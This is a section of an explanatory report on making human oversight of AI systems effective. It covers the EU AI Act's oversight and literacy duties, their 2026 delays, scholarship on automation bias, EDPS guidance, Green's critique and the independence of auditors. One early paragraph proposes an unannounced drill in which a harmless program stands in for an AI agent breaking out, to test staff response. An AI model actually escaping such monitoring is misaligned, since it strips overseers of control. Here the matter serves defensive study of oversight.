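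The explanations are compatible in that case. FAA engineers didn't understand MCAS partly because the people who did would have suffered for explaining it. Training regulators wouldn't have changed that, and neither would giving them more authority, since the FAA could already refuse approval. A duty to report changes and a way for employees to reach the regulator without going through their managers would have helped more. The director of the benefits agency could arrange something similar by having the testers send their unresolved concerns directly to her, instead of receiving a summary from the manager who wants to launch.

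An organisation can find out which problem it has before an accident happens. OpenAI could stage a breakout at an unannounced time, with a harmless program in place of the agent, and record what the staff on duty think and do. If they judge the alert harmless, they need better information about what agents have done before. If they recognise the danger but look for someone to give permission, they need the authority to stop a run themselves. If they have that authority and still hesitate because the run is expensive, the company has to make clear that nobody will suffer for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

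## What laws and official guidance require of overseers and approvers

A law that requires a person to oversee an AI system assumes that the person will notice the system's errors and correct them. Researchers can test that assumption. Some rules try to make oversight effective by telling people about a risk, and others by changing the system or the job, but very few require evidence that it works.

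### What the EU AI Act asks for

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, education and public benefits. The Act divides those duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the benefits tool, the supplier would be the provider and the agency would be the deployer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of a possible "tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

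| Duty | Shortcut it addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Provider enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Accepting output unchecked | Awareness |
| Provider enables overseers to override the output and stop the system (Article 14) | Leaving an error in place because changing it is hard | A change to the system |
| Two people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions (Article 14) | Relying on an earlier checker | A change to the procedure |
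| Deployer appoints competent overseers with authority and support (Article 26) | Naming an overseer who can't do the job | A change to the job |
| Both support their staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Using a system without knowing its limits | Awareness |
| Public bodies assess the effect on people's rights before first use (Article 27) | Approving a system without asking whom it could harm | A written assessment |

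None of these duties expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

The word "separately" in the biometric rule matters, because a second check adds much less when the second person relies on the first.

### Later dates and a weaker duty to train

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as public benefits, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal reference page, puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products, so the duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

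A high-risk system already in use on the starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public agency that launched its tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. This gives the agency a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, possibly including ones that would make oversight easier.

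The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they allow the European Commission to limit Article 14, among others, for some products where other EU safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying both articles. One reason for the delay was late technical standards, which providers still need in order to know what effective oversight means in practice.

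Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the amending regulation, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller ones.

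The change may reduce safety only slightly, because there is only weak evidence that general warnings and courses help people spot errors. But it makes the duty harder to test, because an agency can now comply by running a course even if nobody learns from it.

### Can a law require people to remain aware of a bias?

*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, examines the wording of Article 14. To their knowledge, the article is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, and the legislative history contains no explanation for this.

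They mainly object that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the organisations that should bear it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and how staff answer for their decisions. The supplier of the benefits tool could print a warning about automation bias in the manual while the agency gave caseworkers 20 seconds per file, and each could claim to have done its part.

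Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective, a provider should have to take measures that reduce automation bias, and that a printed notice isn't enough. They also think it plausible that Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty for the causes of bias they control. The Act doesn't spell out either duty.

Enforcement would be difficult even then, because one wrong decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the logs to see how long each decision took. If a caseworker confirmed 400 flags in under five seconds each, the log would be stronger evidence of bias than any single mistake.

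A provider worried about fines could also design a system that encourages overseers to doubt it too much. Overseers would then reject more correct output, and the harm would fall on the deployer and the people affected. The Act has no matching clause about under-reliance.

Some systems on the high-risk list may not have to meet Article 14. A provider can decide for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. But people may follow a system even when it is only meant to support them.

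Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The most demanding version of this proposal would require testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would accept the cost for every high-risk system.

EU data protection law gives people some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked beyond the human's formal role and asked whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

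### False assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that can make oversight fail, with a real case for each. The document is advisory and does not interpret the law.

One assumption that can fail is that a person with formal authority is able to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overruling because they feared scrutiny from above.

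Another assumption, that overseers will want to protect the people affected, does not always hold. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

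The paper advises matching the time staff are given to the decision, since confirming that a photo shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether she is breaking the law. Staff must be able to overrule the system without fearing consequences from their employer. Their training should include examples of the system's own failures and what to do about them. It should also cover whether a false alarm or a missed case does more harm, which would help a caseworker decide how readily to object.

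This advice is more specific than Article 26, which mentions training and authority but not time. It is also more useful than a general course because it concerns the particular system. However, the cases show that oversight can fail under bad conditions, not how much it would improve if an organisation followed the advice. The Boeing 737 MAX case also fits poorly, because the EDPS attributes the crashes partly to over-reliance on a function that the pilots' manual had left out.

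The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of the overseers as well as the system. It mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure could reflect well-founded trust, as the paper acknowledges. The EDPS also recommends planting test cases, which could help an auditor find out whether it does.

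### Should agencies first have to show that oversight works?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for human involvement to be "meaningful".

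Green found problems with each approach. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people overrule algorithms for good reasons, but American judges have often overruled them to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. None of the seven documents that called for "meaningful" involvement defined it precisely enough to test whether an agency had achieved it.

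A ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court illustrates the confusion. The court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, but upheld one man's sentence by reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it isn't allowed to change any decision.

He also argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it reassures the public and shifts blame to junior staff. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, even though he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

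Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it before adopting it. Researchers would test people and the algorithm together in a laboratory, first with lay people and then with practitioners. The agency would have to publish the results and get approval through a democratic process, such as a city council vote, before using the algorithm. It would then have to keep monitoring how staff used it. None of the policies Green reviewed required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before launch.

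His counts cover only the documents he found, and ten of the 41 concern American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. The evidence on experts also doesn't fully support his claim that people generally can't oversee algorithms. He cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of an algorithm's errors. But if oversight works in some offices and fails in others, that is a good reason to test it in each one.

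Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose caseworkers using the benefits tool catch 60 of 100 planted errors, and a similar group without it catches 70. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the agency couldn't tell whether the tool had made its staff worse at catching errors. With 1,000 planted errors in each group, the margin would fall to about 4 points. That is a lot of work for a small office, but agencies that use the same tool in similar ways could share it.

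Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public body to describe how it will arrange human oversight. Unlike the first part of Green's proposal, which is otherwise similar, it doesn't require evidence that the arrangement catches errors. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire template to simplify the assessment. As with the surgical checklists in Ontario, a completed form won't show whether anyone carried out the checks.

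### Outside judgement for approvers

For most uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including public benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance. An approver who can't judge that assessment needs either better information from the provider or an independent examination of the system.

The 2026 amendments help agencies get information from suppliers in one situation. If an agency turns a supplier's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the agency takes on the provider's duties. The supplier must then tell the agency about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it access for testing. This addresses the shortcut of letting the supplier decide what to mention. However, a supplier can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one.

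Three American measures address the problem of approvers signing on trust by involving outsiders. Illinois's annual audits, due from 2028, come closest to a requirement to prove that safeguards work. But auditors can show this only by testing the safeguards, which is much harder than checking that a company followed its own procedures. And if a developer releases a new version every month but the yearly audit covers only the current one, 11 of the year's 12 versions go unexamined.

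An approver who cannot judge an AI system may also be unable to judge its auditor. California's register of AI auditors addresses this problem, but its usefulness depends on what auditors must do to be listed. If they only have to give their name and address, an approver can use the register to find an auditor but not to assess the auditor's skill.

The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, which could give directors a source of information other than the managers who want to launch. But the accord is voluntary, so it is weakest when an audit would delay a valuable product. And if committee members can't question the auditor's methods, they would be taking the auditor's word instead of the developers'.

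Who chooses and pays the auditor can affect the findings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, and AI safeguards are harder to measure than factory emissions.

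Having someone other than the manufacturer pay a reviewer isn't enough unless someone also checks the reviewer's work. The Ministry of Defence, rather than the manufacturer, paid QinetiQ, which still supported the Nimrod sign-off without reading the reports.

The AI Act now allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises directly, so the company being examined doesn't choose them. The EDPS discusses Laux's proposal to limit auditors' terms or rotate auditors, which would give them less time to grow close to the companies they examine.

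None of this shows that an auditor can find faults. A regulator could test whether auditors can by giving them a system with 20 known faults, including some that affect only a small group of users, and publishing how many each auditor found. The director of the benefits agency can't evaluate an auditor's methods, but she could see that one firm found 17 faults and another found 6.
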